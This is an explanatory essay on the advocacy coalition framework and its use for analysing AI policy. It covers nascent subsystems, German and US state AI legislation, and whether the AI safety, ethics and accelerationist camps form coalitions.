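# The advocacy coalition framework and the camps in AI policy

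## What does the advocacy coalition framework say?

The advocacy coalition framework (ACF) is a model of how governments adopt, keep and change policies. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed it in the 1980s, and scholars have since applied it to subjects from water and nuclear power to schools. In Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith's account, coalitions compete over policy on any one topic, usually for a decade or more. A coalition's members, who can include legislators, civil servants, lobbyists, scientists and journalists, hold similar beliefs about the topic and work together to turn them into policy. The laws in force at any moment reflect the beliefs of whichever coalition has been winning.

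When Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith began their work, policymaking was usually described as a sequence of stages: a problem reaches the agenda, officials draw up options, a legislature adopts one, agencies carry it out and somebody evaluates the result. This sequence is useful for organising a textbook, but it is a weak explanation because it gives no reason why anything moves from one stage to the next. Weible and Nohrstedt, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, list this among several complaints that led to the new model. Its founders also thought that researchers neglected scientific and technical information, studied periods too short to show how a policy turned out, and borrowed an unrealistic view of people as rational calculators from economics. In *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988), Sabatier responded with a model that covers a decade or more and centres on policy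 subsystems and the belief systems of the coalitions inside them.

### Subsystems, beliefs and coalitions

A policy subsystem consists of the people and organisations that regularly try to influence policy on one topic in one territory, such as water policy in a single river basin. Subsystems sit inside larger ones, as the basin's does inside regional and national water policy, and overlap with others, such as transport. Earlier American research had concentrated on the "iron triangle" of legislative committees, interest groups and agencies, but Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith counted anyone who tries to shape the outcome, including scientists, consultants and the media. Ordinary citizens are a partial exception. ACF scholars treat them as supporters of a coalition rather than members, according to *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025).

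The framework assumes that people have limited time and attention, so they rely on what they already believe to decide which information to notice and which to trust. It sorts these beliefs into three levels. An invented dispute over whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre shows how the levels differ.

- Deep core beliefs are basic values and views of the world that apply to every policy area and hardly ever change. How far personal freedom should yield to the common good is one.
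- Policy core beliefs concern one policy area as a whole: how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts and who should act. In the city, people disagree over whether traffic does real harm and whether the council has any business pricing it.
- Secondary beliefs are views on particular rules, thresholds, budgets and procedures, such as the size of the charge or the hours when it applies. They change most easily.

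Two of the framework's hypotheses follow from this ordering. The first is that members of a coalition agree far more on the policy core than on secondary matters. The second is that, under pressure, they give up secondary positions before they admit a weakness in the core. A third hypothesis is that the line-up of allies and opponents on a major controversy stays fairly stable for a decade or so. Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed evidence for the third, since studies have found both stable memberships and defections.

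A group is an advocacy coalition only if its members share policy core beliefs and coordinate their political activity to a non-trivial degree. This excludes people who think alike but act separately, and people who strike a tactical bargain while disagreeing about the problem. Coordination may be strong, as when groups write and carry out a joint plan, or weak, as when they exchange information and adjust their own behaviour to a common goal. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, a subsystem usually has between one and five coalitions. Two coalitions may alternate in winning for decades, or one may dominate for long periods against opponents who are disorganised or barely exist.

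People who sympathise with a coalition benefit from the laws it wins whether or not they join. The framework gives two reasons why some join anyway. The first is that working with people who already agree takes little effort, as does weak coordination. The second is the "devil shift", the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith derived it from a finding in psychology that people remember losses better than gains. A campaigner who has won three votes and lost three will dwell on the defeats and exaggerate the power of the people who inflicted them. Coalition members then overestimate the threat from the other side and the harm of doing nothing, which makes them readier to organise but worse at compromise.

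The advocacy coalition framework explains coalitions mainly by their members' beliefs, and whether it should give beliefs so much importance is still debated. Pechmann and Hinkel's *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Policy & Politics, 2026) found that self-interest and societal goals interacted in complex ways.

### How a coalition gets its way

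In the framework, coalitions act under conditions that none of them controls. The physical nature of the problem, the distribution of natural resources, a society's values and the constitution hardly change over the length of a study. Together they determine how open the political system is to outsiders and how much agreement a major change needs. Other conditions can shift within a few years, including the economy, public opinion, the party in government and decisions in neighbouring subsystems. A recession or an election weakens one coalition and strengthens another.

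Within those limits, coalitions use resources, usually listed as legal authority to make decisions, public opinion, information, supporters they can mobilise, money, and skilful leadership. Legal authority matters most, and a coalition is dominant largely because its members hold it. Coalitions also choose venues, places where somebody can make a binding decision, such as a legislature, an agency or a court. A coalition that loses in one venue can try another.

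Some actors, called policy brokers, care less about winning than about limiting the conflict and reaching a reasonable settlement. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith insisted that no job title makes someone a broker, so a researcher has to identify brokers by their behaviour.

The eventual decision rests on a theory. A charge on drivers presupposes that traffic does harm, that drivers respond to prices and that the council is the right body to set them. ACF scholars therefore describe policies as translations of the winning coalition's beliefs, and they grade policies on the same scale as beliefs. A major policy change, such as scrapping the city's charge, alters the policy core of a subsystem, meaning its overall direction. A minor change, such as moving the charge's start from seven to eight in the morning, alters secondary aspects.

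### Four paths to policy change

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith at first held that major policy change, unless imposed by a higher level of government, could come only from a significant disturbance outside the subsystem. A 2007 revision expanded the possible paths to four.

Events outside the subsystem happen beyond its territory or topic and are largely out of its members' control. One example is the Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania, which Nohrstedt studied for its effect on Swedish nuclear policy. Events inside the subsystem include crises, scandals and policy failures on its topic. An accident at a Swedish reactor would have been an inside event. The distinction matters because people assign blame more readily for events inside an incumbent's own subsystem.

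Policy-oriented learning is a lasting change in beliefs or intentions that comes from experience or new information about policy. It happens easily within a coalition, where it mostly strengthens members' existing beliefs. Learning across coalitions is harder, and most of the hypotheses concern the conditions that favour it. It should be more likely when conflict is moderate, because opponents have more pressing concerns when there is too little conflict and become defensive when there is too much. It also helps to have a forum that follows professional norms and is prestigious enough that experts from both sides must attend. Problems with accepted data and measurable quantities should produce more learning than those without. Problems in natural systems should also produce more learning than those in social systems, because people can plan their behaviour around the study. New evidence may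 persuade the brokers even if neither coalition changes its position.

There is little evidence on learning. Weible and Nohrstedt said it was the area that most needed work, and one study they cite, on Danish pharmacy policy, found that opponents learned from each other about the policy core, contrary to the theory's predictions. Leifeld and Brandenberger, in *Endogenous coalition formation in policy debates*, go further, saying that policy process theory has yet to explain how learning works. They propose three ways actors in a debate adopt or refuse beliefs: copying allies, exploring ideas from outside their own circle, and distancing themselves from opponents.

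The last path is negotiated agreement. Its main trigger is a "hurting stalemate", in which both coalitions find the present situation unacceptable and neither has another venue to try.

According to Weible and Nohrstedt, at least one of the four paths, or some combination of them, is necessary for change in a programme's policy core, but none is sufficient. An accident, for example, gives a coalition an opportunity, but the coalition may fail to use it.

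Another hypothesis is that the policy core of a government programme will not change significantly while the coalition that created the programme stays in power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes the change, as when a national government forces a charge on a reluctant city. The phrase "in power" is ambiguous in a system with two legislative chambers, a president and courts. Heinmiller's *Advocacy Coalitions, Power and Policy Change* (Policy & Politics, 2023) ties it to control of veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a change legally needs. A coalition defending the status quo can block major change if it controls even one veto player. Once it controls none, major change becomes possible, though not certain.

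### How researchers identify coalitions

Coalitions seldom publish membership lists, so researchers have to infer them. One method is to ask. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, surveyed organisations involved in three young Swiss policy issues: fracking, food waste and resistance to antibiotics. Each organisation rated the priority of aims such as economic efficiency and environmental compatibility, which the researchers treated as policy core beliefs. Each also said how far it agreed with particular measures, which served as secondary beliefs. For every pair of organisations the researchers then computed a distance. If *b* stands for an organisation's rating of an item, the distance between organisations *i* and *j* over all items *k* is

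d(i, j) = √ Σₖ (bᵢₖ − bⱼₖ)²

so that zero means identical answers. A clustering program sorted organisations with small distances into groups. Coordination got its own question: from a list of the others, each organisation picked those with which it strongly coordinated its actions on the issue. The weakness of surveys is that people do not answer them. In the fracking case 22 of 41 organisations replied.

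Testimony avoids that problem, since witnesses at legislative hearings have already spoken and the transcripts may go back decades. Researchers code each statement for the speaker's position on a fixed list of questions. Discourse network analysis extends this method to newspapers and other public texts. Researchers code who supports or rejects each claim and link actors who agree. Leifeld's *Discourse Network Analysis* describes how the coded statements yield networks of agreement and of conflict, and the University of Konstanz's *Heated Debates* describes the software he wrote for this analysis.

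As a small example of the arithmetic, suppose four actors in the invented city have made public statements on three claims. A plus means support and a minus means rejection.

| Actor | Traffic in the centre is a serious health problem | The city should charge drivers to enter | Any revenue should go to buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' association | + | + | + |
| Cycling group | + | + | − |
| Chamber of commerce | − | − | + |
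| Taxi drivers' union | − | − | no statement |

*Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) counts agreements and conflicts between each pair of actors, claim by claim. Two actors agree on a claim if their positions have the same sign, so rejecting the same claim counts as agreement, and they conflict if the signs are opposite. A claim is not counted if either actor is silent on it. The number of agreements or conflicts is the strength of that link between the two actors, and subtracting conflicts from agreements gives each pair a single score.

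| Pair | Agreements | Disagreements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents and cyclists | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Residents and chamber | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Residents and taxi drivers | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Cyclists and chamber | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Cyclists and taxi drivers | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Chamber and taxi drivers | 2 | 0 | +2 |

Only two pairs have positive scores, so the residents and cyclists form one group, and the chamber and taxi drivers form the other. If the score counted only agreements, without subtracting disagreements, the residents and the chamber would also be linked, because both want the money spent on buses, and the two groups would merge into one.

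Real studies have more actors and need more care. *Actors in Multi-Sector Transitions* (2023), a study of the German debate over hydrogen, covers 63 actors and 257 coded statements, after excluding actors with fewer than three statements. It also divides each link by the average number of statements the two actors made, because otherwise the actors who spoke most would look best connected. In the invented city, the link between the chamber and the taxi drivers would become 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8, and the link between the residents and the cyclists would become 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

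The result depends heavily on which claims the researcher codes. If the researcher leaves out the claim about health, the residents score zero with both the cyclists and the chamber, so they no longer belong to either group.

These tables don't prove coordination. The residents and the cyclists may never have met, and the taxi drivers may avoid the chamber of commerce. The scores measure shared beliefs, the first condition for a coalition, and only if the claims capture policy core beliefs. To show coordination, the second condition, a researcher needs other evidence, such as joint letters, planning meetings, shared staff or survey answers. People who share beliefs don't always coordinate more with each other than with outsiders. In the Swiss food waste case, Ingold and colleagues found that members of one belief group reported 17% of the possible coordination ties among themselves and 25%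 of the possible ties to the group with different beliefs. Food waste was a new issue there, and beliefs and alliances are often unsettled in such nascent subsystems.

### The framework's record

The first evaluations of the framework came from people close to it. In *Evaluating the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier (1994) reviewed six case studies by various authors, one on Canadian education and the others on American transport, telecommunications, water, environmental and energy policy. They judged that the cases generally supported the framework, and used them to make several revisions to it.

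Use of the framework then spread quickly. *Themes and Variations* (Weible, Sabatier and McQueen, 2009) reviewed 80 applications from roughly two decades. *There and Back Again* (Pierce, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) found 161 more from 2007 to 2014, by first authors in 25 countries. Environment and energy was the most common subject, and most of the work was qualitative. This popularity shows that researchers find the vocabulary useful, but it is weak evidence that the hypotheses are true.

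A better test is *Policy Change* (2017), a review in *Policy Studies Journal* of 148 policy processes in 67 articles from the same years. Its abstract reports that researchers often named several paths to change for the same case, rarely used many of the framework's other concepts, and needed to be clearer about what they were doing. The counts below come from Knowt's *Policy Change*, a set of study notes on the article. Of the 148 processes, 131 ended in policy change and 17 did not.

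| Path | Cases of change (131) | Cases where it was the only path | Cases without change (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events outside the subsystem | 78 | 20 | 10 |
| Policy-oriented learning | 73 | 16 | 7 |
| Negotiated agreement | 41 | 13 | 2 |
| Imposed by a higher jurisdiction | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Events inside the subsystem | 13 | 1 | 1 |

The first row suggests that outside events are a poor predictor of policy change. They were present in 60% of the cases where policy changed and 59% of those where it did not. The comparison is rough, because there were only seventeen cases without change and scholars chose them because they were interesting, but it fits the claim that outside events are insufficient to change policy. Outside events were also involved in 18 of the 28 major changes, as Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith had expected. Other details fit the framework less well. Researchers reported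 a hurting stalemate in only 12 of the 41 negotiated agreements, though theory makes it the main trigger. They classed only 48 of the 131 changes as major or minor, so it is unclear whether the hypotheses about the policy core apply to the other 83.

Critics of the framework have a more basic worry, that so many paths make failure hard to detect. One major change without an outside disturbance would have refuted the original hypothesis. To refute the revised version, a critic must find a major change with no outside event, inside event, learning or negotiation, and at least one of these is nearly certain to occur over ten years in any busy area of policy. Eight of the 131 changes in the review had no identified path, but the researchers may not have looked for one. Some categories are also loosely defined. Public opinion, for example, counts as both an outside event and a coalition's resource.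 In a chapter also called *The advocacy coalition framework*, Dowding argues that most of the hypotheses are relatively trivial and that few have empirical confirmation.

Defenders answer partly by separating the framework from the theories inside it. The framework supplies shared terms and assumptions, and only the narrower theories contain claims that evidence could refute. *Plus ça Change, Plus C'est La Même Chose* (Wellstead, 2017) describes a "Lakatosian" research programme, named after the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, in which scholars keep a core of assumptions and revise the hypotheses around it as results come in. The revisions have continued, most recently in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025), which contains eleven case studies and proposals for adapting the model.

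But Lakatos also held that a revision is progress only if it predicts something new, and adding paths until every case fits makes the framework predict less. Weible and Nohrstedt in effect concede part of this when they call the link between a path and an actual change underdeveloped. They want studies that trace how an event moved resources from one coalition to another, and how the coalition that gained them used them. Heinmiller's version of the hypothesis about power is a better model for revising the framework because researchers can test it. It would be wrong if a major change went through while the defenders of the old policy still controlled a veto player and no higher jurisdiction had stepped in.

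## Is AI policy settled enough to have advocacy coalitions?

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith developed the framework with long disputes in mind, in which the participants know the subject, each other and roughly what they want. Ingold, Wiget and colleagues note in *New issues on the agenda* that it is a model of mature subsystems. AI policy is young and may not be a single subject. A law on hiring software concerns employment, a law on facial recognition concerns policing, and others concern defence, insurance or consumer protection. Each of those fields already has its own agencies, lobbyists and long-running disputes. Anyone trying to name the coalitions that compete over AI first needs to know whether AI policy is a subsystem at all.

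### Nascent and mature subsystems

A nascent subsystem is one whose problem definitions, members and coalitions are not yet settled. Ingold and colleagues, whose Swiss surveys the previous section described, recognise one by three signs. The issue is new to the political agenda, or people have started to see an old issue differently. Governments have adopted no policy on it, or only a very recent one. Nobody is sure which level of government should deal with it. In a mature subsystem, established coalitions largely control what reaches the agenda, policies have changed several times, and responsibilities are clear. A subsystem's age is a poor guide to its maturity, because some mature quickly and others stay unsettled for years.

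People facing a new issue often haven't worked out their own position, so they can't easily tell who their allies are. In *Drivers for policy agreement in nascent subsystems*, Ingold, Fischer and Cairney studied fracking policy in the United kingdom and two Swiss cantons to test whether people agree with those who share their beliefs, with scientists and powerful organisations, or with those they already know from earlier work. Earlier contact mattered far more than the other two. This is awkward for a framework that explains alliances by shared beliefs, since an early alliance may reflect little more than who had worked together before.

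Not every nascent subsystem matures, because an existing subsystem may absorb the issue. In that case, Ingold and colleagues expect the coalitions on the new issue to copy the old ones. If the issue forms its own subsystem, they expect fragmented beliefs and alliances of convenience at first. Both could happen at once with AI. For example, employment policy could absorb hiring software while some other part of the field becomes independent.

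### From confusion to coalitions

*A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Garic and Leifeld, 2025) describes how coalitions might emerge from this early confusion. It distinguishes solution-oriented actors, such as governments, parties and health services, which answer to a broad public, from vested interests, such as an airline association or a teachers' union, which answer to a narrow membership.

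During problem discovery, solution-oriented actors know so little that they support almost any proposal, so they agree even across party lines. Vested interests already know what they stand to lose and ask for protection. Differentiation begins once there are enough proposals to compare, and both kinds of actor split into small groups over which remedies they prefer. During consolidation, these groups find that they cannot win alone and fear that their opponents will combine first, so they merge into two or more coalitions, each containing both kinds of actor.

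Each stage should leave a visible pattern in a network that links actors who agree:

| Stage | Sign in the network | Evidence from Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Problem discovery | One large central cluster, with small clusters of vested interests at the edge | Seen in March 2020 |
| Differentiation | The central cluster breaks into several, and the clusters at the edge divide further | Seen in October and November 2020, less clearly among vested interests |
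| Consolidation | The small clusters merge into two or more large, opposed ones | Not observed |

The evidence comes from Britain's response to COVID-19, which Garic and Leifeld chose because the problem was new and almost nobody had a ready position on it. They applied discourse network analysis to articles about lockdowns in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Telegraph*. They found 523 statements from 113 organisations for the period from 9 to 22 March 2020, and 1,631 statements from 248 organisations for 14 October to 5 November.

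In March the central cluster contained the prime minister, the National Health Service, the World Health Organization and SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group. Charities, business groups, airlines and the Rugby Football League were at the edges, mostly asking for money or exemptions. By the autumn SAGE had moved from the government's cluster to one with the Labour Party and regional governments, which thought the restrictions too weak. Police organisations supported coercive measures, while religious organisations and some Conservatives worried about civil liberties.

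The data stop before the third stage, so Garic and Leifeld infer consolidation from later arguments over vaccination and bailouts, which ran along similar lines. They also built the model from this one case, so it can't be tested on the same case, as they acknowledge. Some of the pattern may come from their choices. They picked the number of clusters partly on theoretical grounds, and their two network diagrams use different thresholds for link strength, 0.111 for March and 0.4 for the autumn. A higher threshold leaves out more weak links, which by itself makes a network look more fragmented. A pandemic also forces decisions within weeks, which few AI questions have done. Given these limits, the model is most useful as a list of things to look for.

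### AI policy in Germany, 2017 to 2019

Germany adopted a national AI strategy in November 2018. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem* (2024), Lemke, Trein and Varone examined the debate in the year before and the year after. They coded 6,421 statements: 3,762 from a government consultation, 2,081 from parliament and 578 from two newspapers. For each statement, they recorded the speaker and which established policy area, such as health or transport, the speaker connected with AI.

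Most speakers treated AI as technology and innovation policy. Beyond that, they mostly connected it to their usual subjects. The health ministry discussed AI only in relation to health, and the transport ministry only in relation to transport. In parliament, the Greens linked AI to the environment, the far-right AfD to crime, and the Left party to civil rights and social welfare. The two governing parties kept closer to the priorities of their own strategy, especially education and commerce. In the consultation, firms, business associations and scientists connected technology with the economy, while citizens' groups mostly raised other subjects. Lemke and colleagues found little open conflict between business and citizens' groups, because the two largely discussed different things.

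In 2023 the same team published an analysis of how mature the German debate was over the same two years. The team assumed that people in a nascent subsystem raise different problems and remedies in different places, and that these converge as the subsystem matures, even if people still disagree about them. Technology, commerce and education were prominent in the newspapers, parliament and the consultation, but the remedies varied more. Speakers in the newspapers concentrated on regulation and action by private bodies, while members of parliament concentrated on investment, information and education. In the second year regulation became more prominent in both places, and the two agendas became more similar. The consultation took place only once, so it could not show a trend. The team concluded that German AI policy was still closer to nascent than mature.

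The convergence is modest evidence that the field has matured. A national strategy gives everyone the same document to discuss, and a year is too short to tell whether they would keep discussing it. A shared agenda is also much less than a coalition, because two ministries can both talk about regulating AI while each has a different rule in mind for its own field. All of this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it describes the field's early years, when existing organisations were adding AI to their other concerns.

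### American states before party lines formed

The best evidence on how AI relates to established political divisions comes from American state legislatures. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined a survey of legislators with case studies of laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%.

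Legislators agreed a good deal about the problem. Of those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96% wanted AI to be managed carefully. Asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern rather than something easy to address. A statistical analysis of 91 complete responses found that legislators divided mainly between promoting innovation and managing risk, and that this division had little to do with party.

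They agreed less about what governments should do. Formal government regulation had the support of 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8% wanted to leave the industry to regulate itself. Views on particular uses also varied:

| Use of AI | Democrats who thought the risks outweighed the benefits | Republicans who thought so |
|---|---|---|
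| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Parties disagreed most where they already disagreed about the underlying subject.

The sample was small, with about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. The partisan gap over formal regulation is large enough to show up even in a sample this size, but the survey could easily have missed a real difference of fifteen points on another question. A result of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of consensus. Republicans were also overrepresented, at 65% of the sample against 54% of all state legislators, and legislators who answer an email about AI may care about it more than their colleagues do.

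The case studies show how legislators responded to actual bills. Idaho's HB 118, of 2019, concerned software that courts use to assess defendants before trial. Its supporters first argued that such tools let racial bias into decisions about release, and the bill required proof that a tool was free of bias. One legislator denied that the bias existed. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers said that the bail system was the real injustice and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then argued instead that, whatever one thought about bias, nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Legislators then removed the bias requirement but kept public access to the tools' documentation, with no exception for trade secrets, and the amended bill passed unanimously.

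The head of the American Bail Coalition, a trade body for companies that insure bail, was central to drafting HB 118. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the software makes easier. Testimony from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) about an earlier lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions helped interest legislators who had been opposed. Bail insurers and civil libertarians are unlikely to share policy core beliefs about criminal justice, so their overlap on the bill looks much more like the alliance of convenience that Ingold and colleagues expect in a nascent subsystem.

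In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties, requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

The contrast is sharpest in Colorado, where a 2021 bill against discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition in policing and schools won some Republican votes, even though it was stricter. Six academics spoke for it, and only two witnesses spoke against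 it, one from a security trade association and one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

Several of these outcomes came from a tactic that Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. Campaigners frame an issue, choose remedies and recruit supporters to place the issue in the policy subsystem where they have the best chance of success. This differs from venue shopping, which changes who makes the decision. Chaney stayed in the same legislature but moved his bill from the argument about race and criminal justice to a newer one about government use of opaque technology. Colorado's campaigners covered both policing and schools in one bill, which made it harder to see as a vote on the police.

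Four cases can't show how much the framing mattered. Idaho's legislators changed the bill's remedy along with its justification, and dropping a demanding requirement would probably have won votes however the bill was described. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, so they missed campaigns in which reframing failed. Still, reframing depends on AI having no fixed place in politics, and it should become harder as people learn to associate AI bills with a particular party. Jacobson and colleagues think this had begun by 2025, as AI developers coordinated their lobbying better and the parties disagreed more openly.

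### How mature is AI policy in late 2026?

Garic and Leifeld did not study AI, so placing AI policy in their stages is an inference. The evidence for that placement also concerns laws, agencies and parties rather than networks of coded statements.

Problem discovery appears to be over. Almost every legislator in the 2021 survey wanted AI to be managed carefully, but that general wish no longer distinguishes one position from another, because the arguments are now about specific rules and who should make them. The field also shows some signs of consolidation. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws aimed at developers of the most advanced or general-purpose models. The United States has a specialised body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and permanent campaign groups and political action committees work on AI full time. But the center was called the AI Safety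 Institute until 2025, and its purpose changed with the government, so it is weak evidence that the field has settled.

Party positions on AI policy are not stable, at least on the American right. In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside Conservative Coalitions Battling AI Policy* described several conservative coalitions competing for influence over AI policy. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell of the *Daily Signal* reported in April that a "child-first" technology coalition and the accelerationist movement were both lobbying over a proposed federal standard. While organised groups within a party take different sides on an issue, its voters and legislators lack a reliable cue about which position to support.

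Responsibility for AI policy is also unsettled between the federal government and the states. Congress passed no major AI legislation in 2025, according to the American Action Forum's *The Next Phase of AI*. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace conflicting state laws with a single national standard. Chmura's *US AI Framework and the Politics of Deregulation* (2026) describes a continuing conflict between federal and state authorities and an absence of binding federal rules. Ingold and colleagues treat a dispute over which level of government should act as a sign of a nascent subsystem.

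AI policy as a whole is probably in the differentiation stage, but consolidation seems to have started in frontier AI safety, which concerns severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. This area has its own laws, technical bodies and specialists, and its central question, how to control a system that could cause harm on a very large scale, does not fit easily into employment or insurance policy. Other parts of the field look more like cases of absorption. When Colorado's legislators debated insurance algorithms, for example, insurers and consumer groups took their usual sides on a new issue.

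Frontier AI safety is probably a young subsystem within the looser field of AI policy, although its boundaries are weak. For example, a federal law that overrode state AI laws could affect frontier developers, child safety and hiring software at once, and would bring people from all those disputes into the same fight. The case for a separate subsystem would be stronger if the same organisations kept opposing each other on frontier rules for several years, through a change of government, while taking little part in other AI disputes.

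A subsystem also needs a territory, so frontier AI policy in California or the European Union is a better unit of study than "AI policy" in general. The two may have different coalitions. Their laws on frontier or general-purpose models date from 2024 or later, so any coalitions formed around them are too new to test the hypothesis that allies and opponents stay the same for a decade.

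## Are the AI safety, AI ethics and accelerationist camps advocacy coalitions?

Writers on AI policy often sort its participants into three camps. AI safety advocates worry about severe or even existential harm from very capable systems. AI ethics advocates worry about discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes. Accelerationists worry about regulation that slows the technology down. A camp is an advocacy coalition only if its members both share beliefs and coordinate. In the United States, the organisations around AI safety come closest to meeting both conditions. The accelerationists have at least one well-funded political organisation, while the ethics camp is hard to find as a separate bloc. The broadest alliance in American AI politics, which opposes federal override of state laws, includes people from different camps and many who belong to none.

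### What each camp believes

The table below is a synthesis, and members of a camp need not hold every belief in its column. The safety column draws on *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The ethics column draws on the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who urged Congress to issue clear guidance because AI's harms are "already affecting us today". The accelerationist column draws on two testimonies from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In one, *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, Adam Thierer asked for a federal moratorium on new AI mandates. The other presented competition with China as a contest over free speech as well as technology.

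In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) separate stereotypes of safety and ethics researchers from what they see as the real differences between the two groups. Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the intellectual history of both fields in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*.

| Belief | AI safety | AI ethics | Accelerationist |
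|---|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Everyone's interests count, including those of future generations | People who carry the heaviest burdens of injustice come first | Economic freedom and free speech matter most, and state control threatens both |
| Policy core: the problem | Future AI systems that nobody can control | Discrimination, surveillance and exploitation happening now | Rules that slow innovation and weaken America against China |
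| Policy core: its cause | Capabilities grow faster than methods of control | AI reproduces social inequality, and companies do not answer for it | Legislators pass confusing mandates before they understand the technology |
| Policy core: who should act | Governments, together where possible, with technical experts | Legislatures and regulators, with a say for the people affected | Companies, while Congress restrains other regulators |
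| Secondary | Tests of the most capable models, tools for pacing development | Impact assessments, checks for bias | A temporary moratorium on new mandates |

The deep core row is the least certain, because people asking for a rule seldom state their basic values. The moratorium is also hard to place. It looks secondary because it is a specific measure with a time limit, but it settles whether the states may regulate AI at all, and the question of who should act belongs to the policy core.

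### Different problems, same measures

Bristow and colleagues think much of the dispute between safety and ethics advocates comes from disagreement about how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Someone who thinks this is likely will see biased hiring software as a comparatively small problem, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see money spent on preventing it as money taken from people whom AI is already harming. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to restrain AI companies and thought the letter dwelt on speculation.

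The two camps nevertheless want many of the same laws. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) lists independent audits, disclosure by developers, public tracking of AI incidents, clear liability, better ways of measuring AI systems, and more expertise in government. The camps' reasons differ. For example, ethics advocates want a record of incidents to show whom AI has harmed, while safety advocates want early evidence of how a more capable system might fail. Arnold and Toner wrote to encourage cooperation, so they had reason to stress the overlap, but Bristow and colleagues also found that both sides support many of the same proposals.

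Safety and ethics advocates agree on many secondary matters, so they could be allies on a bill about audits. But they disagree about much of the policy core, which makes them poor candidates for a single coalition. They would disagree again once an auditor with a limited budget had to choose between testing a model for racial bias and testing whether it helps people make biological weapons.

This conclusion depends on how broadly the subsystem is defined. If the subject is AI policy as a whole, the central question may be whether governments should regulate AI companies, and the safety and ethics camps agree on that. Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) treats them as one opponent. Arnold and Toner note that it puts "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together under the heading "The Enemy". If the subject is frontier AI, the central question becomes where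 the danger comes from, and the two camps disagree about that.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined authors of the same category. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. But 51% of authors with at least two papers counted as "mixed" because their work matched keywords from both fields, so many researchers do not belong neatly to either. Co-authorship is also a poor guide to who works together politically, since people can lobby together without writing a conference paper.

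### Do researchers find three camps?

The number of camps depends on who counts them and how. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also has three, but the third consists of "warriors", who speak of national security and competition. Some of them asked for regulation and others fought it, so they would not all fit the accelerationist column above. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found only two clusters of belief. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool, much like other software, while those in the second expect future AI to be an uncontrollable agent and favour caution in deploying it. An ethics researcher and an accelerationist could both belong to the "tool" cluster but want opposite laws.

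Wang (2024), in *Game changer*, studied American congressional testimony and AI manifestos from 2023 using semantic network analysis, which maps how words and ideas occur together. The debate divided sharply among several pro-technology groups, which emphasised innovation and economic benefits, and several pro-rights groups, which emphasised human rights and safety. Concerns about safety and rights thus fell on the same broad side of the debate.

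Bristow and colleagues object to any short list of camps. People also disagree about whether open models are dangerous, whether AI companies have too much power, and whether a global race is inevitable. Their answers to one question do not reliably predict their answers to another. Researchers using the framework need to be careful about this, because if they start with three labels, they can usually find somebody to put under each.

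### Six clusters in Brussels

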